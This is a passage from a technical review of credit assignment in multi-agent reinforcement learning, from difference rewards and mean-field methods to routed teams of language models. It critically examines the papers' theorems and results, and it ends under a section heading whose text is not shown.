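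Le and Ta tested the learned graph on a foraging game in which agents often had to combine their strength to collect food. In three of the six scenarios, only the strongest agent involved received the local reward. With independent learners, the learned graph's average score over the middle half of runs was 0.89, compared with 0.66 for local rewards and 0.68 for the global reward. With a centralised critic, the scores were 0.85, 0.58 and 0.77, respectively. The learned graph did almost as well as a hand-made one that linked nearby agents.

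In another task with a known graph, the method's advantage over learning from the global reward grew with the number of agents. One hub agent's reward depended on how well the whole team covered a set of landmarks, while every other agent's reward depended only on its own distance to a landmark. Le and Ta added independent random noise to every local reward. The graph let each agent other than the hub learn from two rewards, its own and the hub's, instead of all $n$. This removed most of the noise, so the task favoured the method.

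The learned graph brought no improvement in simulated StarCraft battles. Le and Ta point to two assumptions that may fail. First, the method assumes that each agent's own state determines which agents can affect it next, which is not true if another agent can suddenly move into view. Second, it assumes that agents influence each other through their actions. It detects only the effects of actions, so it can miss agents that influence others mainly through their positions or other parts of their state.

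### Leaving agents out of the critic

Syed and Bai use similar knowledge to decide what a critic needs as input. They draw a Bayesian network of every agent's state, action and reward at each step, with arrows showing which variables directly influence which others. Tracing the arrows back from agent $j$'s rewards shows which agents' states and actions $j$'s critic needs. The network includes arrows for observation, because an agent that sees another may react to it.

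Agent $i$ then adds up the critics for the rewards it can affect and ignores the others. This is less selective than Le and Ta's estimator, which also drops rewards that occur before an action could affect them.

Let $Q^{(j)}$ be the expected return from agent $j$'s local reward, and let $\mathcal D_i$ be the agents dropped from agent $i$'s calculation. Syed and Bai's theorem says that dropping them reduces the variance of the gradient estimate by an amount between

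$$b^2\,\mathbb E\bigg[\Big(\sum_{j\in\mathcal D_i}Q^{(j)}\Big)^2\bigg]+E
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
B^2\sum_{j\in\mathcal D_i}\epsilon_j^2+E.$$

Here $b$ and $B$ are the smallest and largest possible lengths of the score, and $\epsilon_j$ is agent $j$'s largest local advantage. $E$ is the reduction in the critic's error variance multiplied by the average squared length of the score. In the plus-or-minus-one game with exact critics, $E$ is 0 and both bounds equal $n-1$, which is exactly the noise that dropping the other agents removes.

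But the bounds can fail if the dropped values do not average zero. Suppose agent 1 earns its action $a_1=\pm1$ and agent 2 always earns 10. Dropping agent 2's reward lowers the variance by 100, but the upper bound is 0 because agent 2's action has no effect. If agent 1 earned $a_1+10$ and agent 2 always earned $-10$, dropping agent 2's reward would raise the variance from 0 to 100. Subtracting a baseline fixes both cases, but it does not help when a dropped reward varies in a way that cancels noise in a reward the agent keeps.

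Syed and Bai tested the method on networks of warehouses that pass stock to each other. With nine warehouses, agents averaged a reward of $-0.24$ when each critic received information about only the relevant agents and $-0.78$ when each received information about all agents.

In a ring of 40 warehouses, every agent eventually affected every other, so the exact method could not leave any out. It still scored $-13.7$, compared with $-17.6$ for the best of three standard methods with centralised critics. The improvement probably comes from learning a separate critic for each local reward.

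For such dense networks, Syed and Bai propose tracing influence only a few steps back. With two steps, the agents learned fastest and finished with about the same score, while longer traces did worse. Limiting the trace ignores real but delayed effects, so it can bias the gradient. When the agents controlled the temperature of 40 zones in a building, the two-step version again learned fastest, but its final score was slightly lower than the exact version's ($-174$ against $-161$).

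The designer has to know the links in advance. An extra link gives a critic irrelevant inputs, and a missing one leaves out something that affects the reward the critic predicts.

### Replacing the other agents with their average

Mean-field methods suit some systems in which every agent affects every other. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yaodong Yang and colleagues proposed that each agent learn a value $Q(s,a_i,\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the average action of its neighbours, instead of using a critic that takes every agent's action as input. This average is over actions the neighbours actually took, whereas the clamping method described earlier averaged over an agent's own possible actions.

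In the plus-or-minus-one game, the average loses nothing, because

$$G=a_i+(n-1)\bar a.$$

A model with one weight for $a_i$ and another for $\bar a$ can fit $G$ exactly at any team size. The average is also enough in the road example, because total travel time depends only on how many vehicles take the main road.

Using the average choice fails when agents are not interchangeable. Suppose 50 of 100 agents help the group by choosing $+1$ and the other 50 by choosing $-1$. The average choice then provides almost no information about $G$, and the noise variance for one agent stays at about 99. A separate average for each type would solve this, but only if the designer knows each agent's type.

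The average can also hide interactions between particular agents. In the game with 50 pairs, an agent can infer little about its partner's choice from the average of the other 99 choices. Using only the partner's choice would work, but that again requires knowing which agents affect which.

Yang and Liu note that mean-field methods converge to an equilibrium of the simplified game, which may differ from an equilibrium of the original. They left these methods out of their experiments because their agents were not interchangeable.

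### Steering towards a reference state

Yang and Liu's method, descent-guided policy gradient, adds a second learning signal from an engineering model. Let $x$ be a list of quantities that describe the system, such as the load on each server in a data centre. The model supplies a reference $\tilde x$, which lists an efficient value for each quantity under current conditions.

For servers, the reference spreads the total load $C$ in proportion to each server's capacity $\mu_k$:

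$$\tilde x_k=\frac{\mu_k}{\sum_l\mu_l}\,C.$$

This minimizes $\sum_k x_k^2/\mu_k$, a measure of imbalance, for a given total load. The method then measures how far the system is from the reference and how agent $i$'s action changes that distance:

$$d=\frac12\sum_k(x_k-\tilde x_k)^2,\qquad
\frac{\partial d}{\partial a_i}=\sum_k(x_k-\tilde x_k)\,z_{ik},$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the amount that agent $i$'s action adds to $x_k$.

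Suppose two servers have capacities of 3 and 1 and a total load of 8, so the reference loads are 6 and 2. Agent $i$ sends a job of size 1 to the small server, which brings the actual loads to 5 and 3. The derivative is $1\times(3-2)=1$. If the job had gone to the large server, the loads would have matched the reference and the derivative would have been 0. The update therefore makes agent $i$ more likely to choose the large server.

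For a job of fixed size, this signal equals a difference reward for reducing $d$, apart from a constant. It contains little noise from other agents because it depends only on the load of the server the agent chose.

The method combines this signal with the ordinary return $R$, using a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat g_i=\Big[(1-\alpha)R-\alpha\frac{\partial d}{\partial a_i}\Big]\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i).$$

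The agents need the reference only during training. Afterwards, each acts on its own policy without consulting the model.

### When the variance stays constant

Yang and Liu prove that the guidance signal's variance does not grow with the number of agents if the score is bounded, each agent affects a bounded number of the quantities in $x$, and no quantity is likely to change by more than a fixed amount in one step. The last condition depends on the policies. If all the agents prefer the same server, its load can jump by an amount proportional to $n$.

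In the paper's congestion game, the variance of the guidance levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onward, while the variance of the estimate from the shared reward kept growing. If all capacities are equal and the agents choose at random, the exact variance of the guidance is $2(n-1)^3/n^3$, which also approaches 2. In that version, $-d$ is $G/2$ plus a constant, so the guidance reduces noise in the same way as a difference reward for $G$.

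The definition of $x$ also matters. If the designer of the plus-or-minus-one game defines $x$ as the sum of all the choices, with a reference of $n$, the derivative for each agent is $G-n$, which is as noisy as $G$. If $x$ instead lists every agent's choice, with a reference of $+1$ for each, the noise disappears, but the designer has already specified in the reference what every agent should do.

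The combined estimate is noisier than the guidance because it still includes $R$. In the congestion game with 1,500 agents and $\alpha=0.9$, the return contributes $0.1^2\times5{,}700=57$ to the variance, while the guidance contributes about 1.6. At any fixed $\alpha$, the total still grows with the team. Yang and Liu's constant-variance theorem uses the $\alpha$ that minimizes the variance. This $\alpha$ approaches 1 as the team grows, so the true objective receives less and less weight.

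This undermines their theorem that the number of updates does not depend on $n$. The theorem fixes $\alpha$ but uses the constant variance, which requires $\alpha$ to change with $n$. Specifically, $(1-\alpha)^2$ must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. Their bound is proportional to $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, so it then grows at least linearly with $n$. Real training could be faster than this, because the proof ignores any progress that comes from the guidance.

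### Does the guidance change what the agents learn?

Yang and Liu also prove that the guidance does not change the stationary points of the original objective. These are the policies at which the expected gradient is zero, including any optimum that training can settle on. The proof assumes that the reference does not depend on the policies, that the policies are flexible enough to move the system in any useful direction, and that moving towards the reference raises the expected return whenever the system is away from it.

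Together these assumptions are very strong, because they force every stationary point to lie exactly on the reference in every state the agents visit. At a stationary point, no small change in the policies can raise the return, but if the system were away from the reference, moving towards it would raise it. Yang and Liu write that the reference does not have to be reachable, but if it isn't, there are no stationary points for the theorem to preserve.

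If the reference is only close to the optimum, the guidance pulls the result away from the optimum and toward the reference. Suppose the return is $-(x-1)^2$, which is highest at $x=1$, and the reference is 0.8. Learning settles at about 0.84 with $\alpha=0.9$ and at about 0.98 with $\alpha=0.2$. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore reduces the bias but removes less of the noise.

The cloud-scheduling task probably violates the alignment assumption. Yang and Liu prove that moving towards their reference reduces load imbalance, but they have to assume that this also improves the return. The reward penalizes queues and energy use, and the servers differ in efficiency. When there are no queues, moving a unit of load from the most efficient type of server to the least efficient raises its energy penalty by 54%, even if the move balances the load.

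The results fit this explanation. With 50 agents, the best reward was $-8.75$ for $\alpha=0.2$ and $-9.04$ for $\alpha=0.8$, although larger values of $\alpha$ gave faster early learning. The difference in reward is small, and each setting had only three training runs.

### Results with up to 1,500 agents

Yang and Liu tested the method on two simulated systems. In cloud scheduling, agents assigned jobs to servers. In power dispatch, each agent controlled a generator, and the team had to match supply to demand at low cost. They used $\alpha=0.9$ throughout, except in cloud scheduling with 50 or fewer agents, where they lowered it from 0.9 to 0.2 during training. Rewards closer to zero are better:

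| Agents | Cloud: guided agents | Cloud: central Best-Fit | Power: guided agents | Power: central greedy controller | Power: standard automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13.19 | −12.15 | −13.99 | −19.66 | −18.53 |
| 100 | −10.84 | −10.77 | −16.30 | −18.02 | −18.37 |
| 200 | −10.51 | −10.58 | −14.72 | −17.70 | −18.36 |
| 1,500 | −10.41 | −10.66 | −13.83 | −18.15 | −18.49 |

Best-Fit uses information about every server and sends each job to the fullest one that can take it. The guided agents did worse than Best-Fit with up to 100 agents and slightly better with 200 or more, leading by 2.3% at 1,500. Yang and Liu chose the best saved version from each training run using the same ten test scenarios on which they report results, which somewhat inflates this small lead. Random assignment scored $-29.01$ at 1,500 agents, so the guided agents had clearly learned something useful.

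The advantage in power dispatch was larger and appeared at every size. But the engineering model's reference gives each generator a target output, and the guidance compares each agent's command with its own target, so much of the credit assignment problem is already solved.

Training was fast at every size. The agents came within 10% of their final training reward after an average of 5.3 episodes in cloud scheduling and 7.3 in power dispatch. The number of simulator runs per episode fell from 12 with 10 agents to one with 500 or more. In cloud scheduling, a team of 10 therefore needed about 65 runs to reach that level, and a team of 1,500 needed about 6. Training the largest cloud team to that level took about 35 minutes on a laptop.

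Guidance may not be the only cause of this. The agents also shared one network, which can stop the number of episodes from growing with the team even without guidance. In the larger cloud tests, each agent chose only a group of servers, and a fixed Best-Fit rule picked the server within it. Yang and Liu did not test guidance alone, with $\alpha=1$, so the results do not show how much the large teams learned from the shared reward.

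## What experiments show as populations grow

An experiment that measures dilution directly has to train teams of several sizes on $G$ alone and rule out other reasons for larger teams to do worse. *All learning is Local* (Chang, Ho and Kaelbling, 2003) lists partial observability and coordination, along with credit assignment, as persistent obstacles in large games. A larger team also explores more in total, and each member may have more options or less influence.

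### The bar problem

Wolpert and Tumer's first test of the bar problem had 60 players choosing among seven nights, with $G=\sum_k x_ke^{-x_k/3}$ for attendances $x_k$. If the players spread out evenly, about 8.6 of them attend each night, and

$$G=60\,e^{-60/21}\approx3.4.$$

A night adds the most when three players attend. The best arrangement therefore puts three players on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, which adds almost nothing:

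$$G=6\times3e^{-1}+42e^{-14}\approx6.6.$$

One player's effect is small even here. If a player left a good night for the crowded one, $G$ would fall by only 0.08.

Wolpert and Tumer used very simple learners to concentrate on the effects of the rewards. Each player kept a running average of its reward for each night, giving less weight to older weeks. It then chose a night at random, favouring nights with higher averages. A fixed setting called the temperature controlled how random this choice was.

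Over 100 runs, players quickly reached the optimum when their difference reward used the average action as its default. They did quite well when the default was absence, and poorly when it was attending all seven nights. That last default changes the attendance on the six nights the player did not choose, so the reward includes noise from everyone who went on those nights. Players that received $G$ also did poorly.

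In a second test, players attended up to six nights a week. This made attending all seven close to the average action, and the two defaults worked about equally well. The result supports the theory that a default works best when it is close to the agent's average action.

Wolpert and Tumer then varied the number of players from about 40 to 300, raising the constant in the exponent so that each night's capacity grew too. They scored each team on a scale from 0 for even attendance to 1 for the optimum. Players that received $G$ did adequately in small groups but fell further behind as the number of players rose. Group size had much less effect on players that received difference rewards, although the choice of default still mattered.

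All the players in this comparison had the same learner and the same partners to adapt to, and only their rewards differed. Exploration does not easily explain the gap, because players that received $G$ did worse even at their best temperature. However, Wolpert and Tumer measured every team at the same week, so we cannot tell from the results whether a team was learning slowly or had stopped improving. They also do not mention choosing a new temperature for each team size. The range of $G$ grows with the nights' capacity, so a temperature that works well for 60 players may work badly for 300.

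### Air traffic, roads and rovers

*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) tested a more realistic congestion problem in a simulation with 300 aircraft, two congested areas and 20 agents. As in the earlier air-traffic tests, each agent set the spacing between aircraft passing one point, and $G$ penalized both delay and congestion.

Tumer and Agogino compared the exact difference reward, which took one extra simulator run per agent, with two estimates that took none. Each agent recorded the average number of aircraft in each area after each of its actions. The first estimate approximated the counterfactual counts by taking the observed counts, subtracting the average for the action the agent had taken and adding the average for a default action. The second replaced the default action's average with the average over all the agent's actions, which drew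 on more data. Both assume that the agents' effects on the aircraft counts are additive.

| Agents' reward | Episodes | Simulator runs | Score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 44,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimate using the overall average | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Estimate using a default action | 2,100 | 2,100 | −234.4 |
| Exact difference reward | 100 | 2,100 | −277.0 |
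| Global reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| None (best of many random policies) | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

With the same number of simulator runs, agents trained on the exact difference reward for 100 episodes did much better than agents trained on $G$ for 2,100 episodes, so the advantage does not come from extra computation.

The ranking was similar with 50 agents and held over a wide range of team sizes. But the number of aircraft stayed at 300, so each agent in a larger team controlled less traffic. These results show an advantage at many team sizes, but not that the advantage grows steadily as agents are added.

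The learning rule may also have made $G$ look worse than necessary. After each episode, an agent moved its estimate for the chosen action halfway towards the new reward. An estimate that moves a fraction $l$ of the way each time is about as precise as an average of $(2-l)/l$ rewards, which is only three when $l=0.5$. In the plus-or-minus-one game, three trials of each action would be enough to compare them reliably in a team of two, but not in a team of three. More episodes would not help, because each update halves the weight of earlier rewards. Tumer and Agogino found that performance was not overly sensitive to their settings, but a lower learning rate should help most when the reward is noisy.

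Agogino and Tumer (2012) later let the agents delay departures and change routes as well, and used historical traffic from Chicago and New York. Congestion was up to 80% lower with personalized rewards than with $G$.

*Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) compared rewards at fixed team sizes. In one task, 100 agents chose among six sections of a beach, with the same kind of payoff as the bar problem. Difference rewards were among the best methods, while $G$ and local rewards did worse. In another task, 50 agents chose among three routes that shared some roads, so taking one route could slow traffic on another. In the harder version of this task, only the agents with difference rewards reached the optimum.

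Their beach result contradicts a 2016 study by Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, in which difference rewards levelled off at about 8 out of a possible 11. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that the earlier paper's formula for the counterfactual still counts the agent in one place. As printed, the formula gives each agent a reward of $-0.18$ times the value of its section, which would drive agents away from the most valuable sections. This could explain the poor result, but only if the earlier program contained the same mistake.

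The rover results give more direct evidence that the advantage grows with team size. Tumer and Agogino found that rewards aligned with $G$ and sensitive to each rover's own actions did up to four times as well as $G$, and the improvement was larger with more rovers or noisier sensors. Colby and colleagues' approximate difference reward had about twice as large an advantage over $G$ with 100 rovers as with 10. Both studies used evolutionary algorithms, so the short memory of a table-based learner cannot explain their results.

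### Ten thousand sensors

HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer tested teams of up to 10,000 agents in *Combining reward shaping and hierarchies for scaling to large multiagent systems*. As in one of the tests of private exploration, each agent decided whether to switch on an imperfect sensor. The team's reading was the average over the active sensors, and the goal was for their errors to cancel. For example, errors of 0.10, −0.14 and −0.05 average to −0.03, which is closer to zero than any of the three.

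For most team sizes, agents that received $G$ ended with about a tenth of the error of random selection. With up to 1,000 agents, both versions of the difference reward outperformed $G$, by a factor of up to nearly 1,000. With 10,000 agents, the version called the aristocrat utility still did well, but the version that uses an agent's absence as the default did poorly.

This is surprising, because both rewards are factored and remove most of the noise. HolmesParker and colleagues explain that when the default is absence, an agent always earns 0 while its sensor is off. If its first few attempts at switching on go badly, its estimate for "on" falls below 0 and it stays off. With the aristocrat utility, an agent earns a negative reward for staying off when its sensor would have helped, so it can discover the mistake without exploring.

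The exploration rate made this problem worse in large teams. Each of the $n$ agents explored with probability $1/n$, so about one agent explored per episode whatever the team size. This limited the noise from exploration, but each agent explored less in a larger team. Half of an agent's exploratory choices were "on", so over 10,000 episodes an agent that preferred "off" would try "on" about five times in a team of 1,000 and about 0.5 times in a team of 10,000. Many agents in the largest team would never have tried "on" again.

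The low exploration rate must also have held back the agents that received $G$. It kept exploration noise low but gave them few chances to compare their two actions, so their results in the largest teams reflect too few trials as well as dilution. Scores from different team sizes are also hard to compare, because averaging over more sensors reduces the error of random selection roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

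HolmesParker and colleagues then divided the 10,000 sensors into groups of 25 to 200. The agents in each group first learned to reduce their group's error. One control agent per group then learned whether to include the whole group in the final reading. This method reduced the team's error by almost a factor of ten without difference rewards.

The number of sensors stayed the same while fewer agents shared each reward, but agents also explored more often. An agent in a group of 25 explored in one episode out of 25 instead of one in 10,000. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from a less diluted reward and how much from more practice.

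### Small teams against large ones

David Radke and colleagues, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, found that a team can also be too small. In their tasks, some useful actions earn nothing for the agent that takes them. The simplest task has four locations. Visiting one sets a switch, visiting another gives a reward of 1 if the switch is set, and the other two do nothing. An agent on its own earns nothing at the switch, so it has to learn that going there makes a later reward possible. In a team that averages its members' rewards, an agent at the switch gets a share of what its teammates earn at the same moment.

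Radke and colleagues gave each agent its own Q-learning table. A single agent earned 25.2% of the highest possible reward, and a pair earned 66.5%. Larger teams brought no comparable gain, and their agents' value estimates for different actions became more alike.

Agents trained with PPO showed a similar pattern in two more complex games. In Cleanup, agents must clean a river for apples to grow, but only picking apples is rewarded. The average reward was highest with two or four agents and tended to fall in larger teams. In a run with four agents, two cleaned separate parts of the river while the others picked apples. In a run with six, three agents cleaned, and two of them covered the same stretch. In a foraging game where agents needed both food and water, teams of two to four again did best, and a single agent learned nothing useful.

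The paper uses a theorem to explain why large teams do badly. The theorem builds on the paper's result that the variance of an averaged reward vanishes as the team grows. It equates the information that the team's actions carry about the return with the entropy (unpredictability) of the team's reward, and concludes that this information vanishes too.

This conclusion depends on averaging the rewards. In the plus-or-minus-one game, the entropy of $G$ rises from about 4.4 bits with 100 agents to 7.7 bits with 10,000, and dividing $G$ by $n$ would not change that entropy. The result in the proof differs because the proof approximates the average by a normal distribution. The entropy formula for a normal distribution depends on the units of the reward, and its value falls towards minus infinity, not zero, as the variance shrinks.

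However, a similar claim about a single agent is true. In the plus-or-minus-one game, one agent's action carries about 0.007 bits of information about $G$ in a team of 100 and about 0.00007 bits in a team of 10,000. The information shrinks roughly as $1/n$ but is never zero in a finite team, so the theorem does not support the paper's further claim that agents might fail to reach the best joint policy even with unlimited computation. They might still fail for other reasons, such as their teammates' changing behaviour.

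The experimental results have other possible explanations. The Cleanup map stayed the same when the team grew, so more agents had to share a limited supply of apples. Their average reward could have fallen even if they all played perfectly. Radke and colleagues corrected for this in the four-location task by comparing each team with its own optimum, but not in the other two games. Their finding that policies were more random in larger teams is better evidence of a learning problem, because it does not depend on the number of apples.

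In the four-location task, exploration may have made the switch less important. Agents explored 30% of the time, and 10% of moves went to the wrong place. If 15 teammates all try to go to the rewarded location, at least one will end up at the switch by accident in about 79% of steps. A sixteenth agent then has little reason to learn to go there, even if its reward contains no noise. The experiments did not include difference rewards or summed rewards, so they cannot separate this effect from dilution.

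### Two, five and ten schedulers

Yang and Liu compared their guided agents with two standard methods on the cloud-scheduling task. MAPPO is multi-agent PPO with a centralised critic, and IPPO trains each agent with a critic that sees only local information. The table gives each method's average score at its best saved version over five training runs:

| Agents | Guided agents | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
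| 2 | Similar to the others | Similar to the others | Similar to the others |
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

Yang and Liu tried to make the comparison fair. They gave all three methods the same linear models, because MAPPO and IPPO had done badly with neural networks, and chose several settings to keep those two methods stable. They also trained MAPPO and IPPO for 500 rounds, compared with 200 for the guided agents.

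They attribute the widening gap to cross-agent noise. MAPPO did no better than IPPO with 10 agents, which is consistent with this explanation, since a critic that only predicts the team's value does not separate the agents' contributions. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap, given the amount of data. With 24 simulated runs per round, MAPPO and IPPO had 12,000 runs to learn from. Ten separate learners in the plus-or-minus-one game need only 36 episodes, and these schedulers shared their parameters, which should reduce the number further. Scheduling is much harder than that game, but the added difficulty does not come from having nine teammates.

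The task also became harder in other ways as the team grew. There were as many servers as agents, so each agent in the largest team had ten servers to choose from instead of two, and the servers differed in efficiency.

The guided agents also had information that the others lacked, because their training signal came from a model of how the load should be spread. Yang and Liu could have separated the effect of this information from the effect of a less noisy signal by giving every agent a shared reward for bringing the whole system closer to the same reference. Instead, in a test with five agents, they gave MAPPO a hint based on how unevenly the servers were loaded, but the hint was too weak to have any noticeable effect. They conclude that the main problem was assigning credit among agents rather than over time, but this test can't establish that because the hint barely changed the reward.

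They left MAPPO and IPPO out of the larger tests because these methods "fail to converge at these scales". The appendix they cite for this covers only the failed tuning runs with two and five agents described earlier. Methods that struggle with five agents would plausibly also fail with 1,500, but the paper gives no results for MAPPO or IPPO with more than 10 agents.

### Large teams that learn from a shared reward

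Shared rewards have also worked in teams of more than ten. QPLEX learned to win StarCraft battles with up to 27 units. As an example of success in game playing, Yang and Liu cite the 2022 paper that introduced MAPPO, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* by Chao Yu and colleagues. In Bagnell and Ng's ring of computers, teams of about 100 still learned from the global reward, although they needed more examples than small teams. With 10,000 sensors, learning from $G$ was still clearly better than choosing at random.

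Unlike most of the failures, the StarCraft methods usually train one network for all the units. The players in the bar problem, the air-traffic agents, the sensors and Radke and colleagues' agents each learned separately. Parameter sharing removed the dilution in the plus-or-minus-one game, and it should bring some of the same benefit in StarCraft because units in a battle often need similar behaviour in similar situations. Value decomposition methods such as QPLEX also reduce the noise.

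Parameter sharing cannot be the whole explanation, because Yang and Liu's schedulers shared parameters under all three methods, and MAPPO and IPPO still fell behind with five agents. Sharing is also a disadvantage when agents need different behaviour, as schedulers with different servers might. None of these studies trained both shared and separate policies on $G$ at several team sizes. If dilution is the main obstacle, separate learners should need more episodes as the team grows, while agents that share a policy and need the same behaviour should not.

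## Shared reward in teams of language models

Developers also train language models to work in teams, often scoring only one output from the whole team. In a routed team, several models answer the same question and a router picks one answer to send to the user. In a pipeline, one model might plan, the next solve the problem and a third check the solution. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Elai Ben-Gal and Yunjin Tong call this kind of scoring filtered feedback, because the system turns many outputs into one before scoring any. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of 56 core methods for assigning credit in language-model training, treats credit among collaborating agents as a separate level.

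If every agent receives the mark as $G$, the expected gradient is correct, as with any shared reward, but routing adds another source of noise. When one of two candidate answers is right and the other is wrong, $G$ is 1 or 0 depending on which one the router happens to pick, even if both answers are fixed.

In a team of language models, an agent's action is a whole message, so a learner can't average over all possible messages the way COMA averages over actions. But a developer can often restore a conversation to an earlier point and run it again, which isn't possible with real rush-hour traffic.

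### Paying only the selected agent

An alternative is winner-take-all, which gives $G$ to the agent whose answer the router picked and 0 to the others. Ben-Gal and Tong illustrate the problem with this scheme using two agents and a router that picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the marks the two answers would receive. Agent 1's contribution is how much the expected mark would fall if agent 1 were absent and the router had to use agent 2's answer.

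| $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 | Agent 1's average pay | Average $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

Under winner-take-all, agent 1's average reward always equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2. When both answers are right, agent 1 contributes nothing yet receives 0.8.

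This excess reward does no harm if the router's choice doesn't depend on what the agents write. The reward taken from agent 2 then depends only on agent 2's answer, and agent 1 still gains 0.8 by being right, as it would under $G$. The bias appears when an agent can influence the router's choice. Suppose agent 1 is right half the time and agent 2 is right 90% of the time. A more confident style raises agent 1's chance of selection from 0.5 to 0.8 without improving its answers. Agent 1's average reward under winner-take-all rises from 0.25 to 0.40, but agent 2's falls by 0.27, so the team's average mark falls from 0.70 to 0.58.

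Ben-Gal and Tong prove the general result that winner-take-all follows the gradient of the agent's own expected reward, and that its bias is exactly the rate at which the agent takes reward from its competitors. They also trained agents in eight small simulated systems where they could calculate returns exactly. Winner-take-all did worse than shared reward in all eight. On a scale from 0 for the starting return to 1 for the best possible, winner-take-all averaged 0.85 at the end of training and shared reward averaged 0.99.

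### Removal and retention

There are two ways to define an agent's contribution. Removal runs the system without the agent, which makes it a difference reward with absence as the default. Retention keeps the agent and averages over the answers it might have written, as the aristocrat utility does. In the two-agent example, agent 1's contribution under removal is $0.8(R_1-R_2)$, which compares its answer with agent 2's. Under retention it is $0.8(R_1-\bar R_1)$, where $\bar R_1$ is the average mark of agent 1's own answers to that question.

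Removal works well for a router, which can choose from fewer candidates. In a pipeline, removing the solver might leave the checker with nothing to check, but retention still works.

Both contributions depend on which other agents are present. If two agents succeed only together, each contributes 0 alone and 1 when the other is there, so no single number per agent can describe every group. In training, comparing the full team with the team minus agent 1 gives agent 1 the correct expected gradient, because it subtracts a baseline that agent 1 cannot influence. Comparing groups with and without agent 1 when both lack agent 3 may give the wrong gradient, because it rewards agent 1 for improving a team other than the full one. Retention gives the correct gradient for any group, because it averages over the missing agents instead of deleting them.

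### Estimating the marks nobody gave

The removal contribution in a routed team depends on answers that the router did not pick and nobody marked. Ben-Gal and Tong start with a model that predicts a mark $\mu_j$ for answer $j$. Their doubly robust estimator then corrects the prediction whenever the router picks that answer, which happens with probability $p_j$:

$$\hat R_j=\begin{cases}\mu_j+\dfrac{G-\mu_j}{p_j}&\text{if the router picks answer }j,\\[2mm]\mu_j&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

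Suppose the model predicts a mark of 0.6 for a correct answer, whose true mark is 1, and the router picks that answer with probability 0.2. The estimate is $0.6+0.4/0.2=2.6$ when the router picks it and 0.6 when it doesn't, so the average is $0.2\times2.6+0.8\times0.6=1$. The average equals the true mark however poor the predictions are, but a small selection probability $p_j$ makes the individual estimates vary widely.

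The hybrid signal omits the correction from the subtracted baseline, where dividing by $p_j$ causes the problem. This makes the signal a biased estimate of the agent's contribution, but the expected gradient stays correct because the baseline does not depend on the agent's own answer.

To compare such signals, Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts:

$$\text{variance}=\text{floor}+\mathbb E\big[u\,(b-b^*)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[u\,\zeta^2\big].$$

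As in the analysis of COMA's baseline, $u$ is the squared length of the agent's score and $b^*$ is the baseline that minimizes the variance. The second term, the baseline mismatch, is the extra variance from using a different baseline $b$. The last term comes from $\zeta$, the noise, including the router's draw and any estimation error, that remains when all the outputs are fixed. No signal of this form can have variance below the floor.

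A small game with two agents illustrates the trade-off between the parts. Each agent is right half the time, the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.9, and the model always predicts 0.5. Agent 1 scores $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. In this game, the floor is zero.

| Agent 1's signal | Baseline mismatch | Noise | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.298 |
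| Exact removal contribution | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.203 | 1.845 | 2.048 |
| Hybrid | 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.048 |

The doubly robust estimate is about seven times as noisy as $G$, because on the rare occasions when the router picks agent 2, the error in its predicted mark is multiplied by nine. The hybrid does best, but with these predictions it equals $G-0.5$, so a constant baseline would do equally well.

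### Three agents on school mathematics

Ben-Gal and Tong tested the signals on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Their agents were copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with different instructions and separate trainable weights. Each agent wrote four answers per problem, and the router picked once from each of four sets of candidates. The training program then subtracted the average of the agent's other three signals from each signal, so shared reward already had a simple baseline.

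The table gives each signal's mean squared update relative to shared reward, which in this test was almost entirely noise:

| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 |

The exact contribution serves only as a benchmark, because calculating it required grading every answer. The doubly robust estimate got worse as the router became more confident. For the agent that the router picked most, it ended up 39 times as noisy as shared reward.

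The hybrid's predictions required no training, since each was the share of the other answers to the same problem that ended in the same number. When the hybrid used the router's learned predictions instead, it was slightly noisier than shared reward, at 1.10.

The ranking also reversed under the standardization used in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. GRPO divides each signal by its standard deviation across the answers to a question, which scales up small signals. With this scaling, the hybrid's mean squared update was 1.92 times that of shared reward. Rescaling enlarges both the useful part of an update and the noise, so this ratio alone does not show that the hybrid would learn more slowly.

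With three agents, less noise did not lead to better training. Over seven runs, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the doubly robust estimate, and none of the differences was clear. After the first five runs, the hybrid had led the doubly robust estimate by 2.9 points, with a p-value of 0.007. That lead disappeared after two more planned runs, largely because one agent's accuracy fell from 54% to 22%. Shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid with three agents, so reducing the noise could bring little improvement.

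### From three agents to nine

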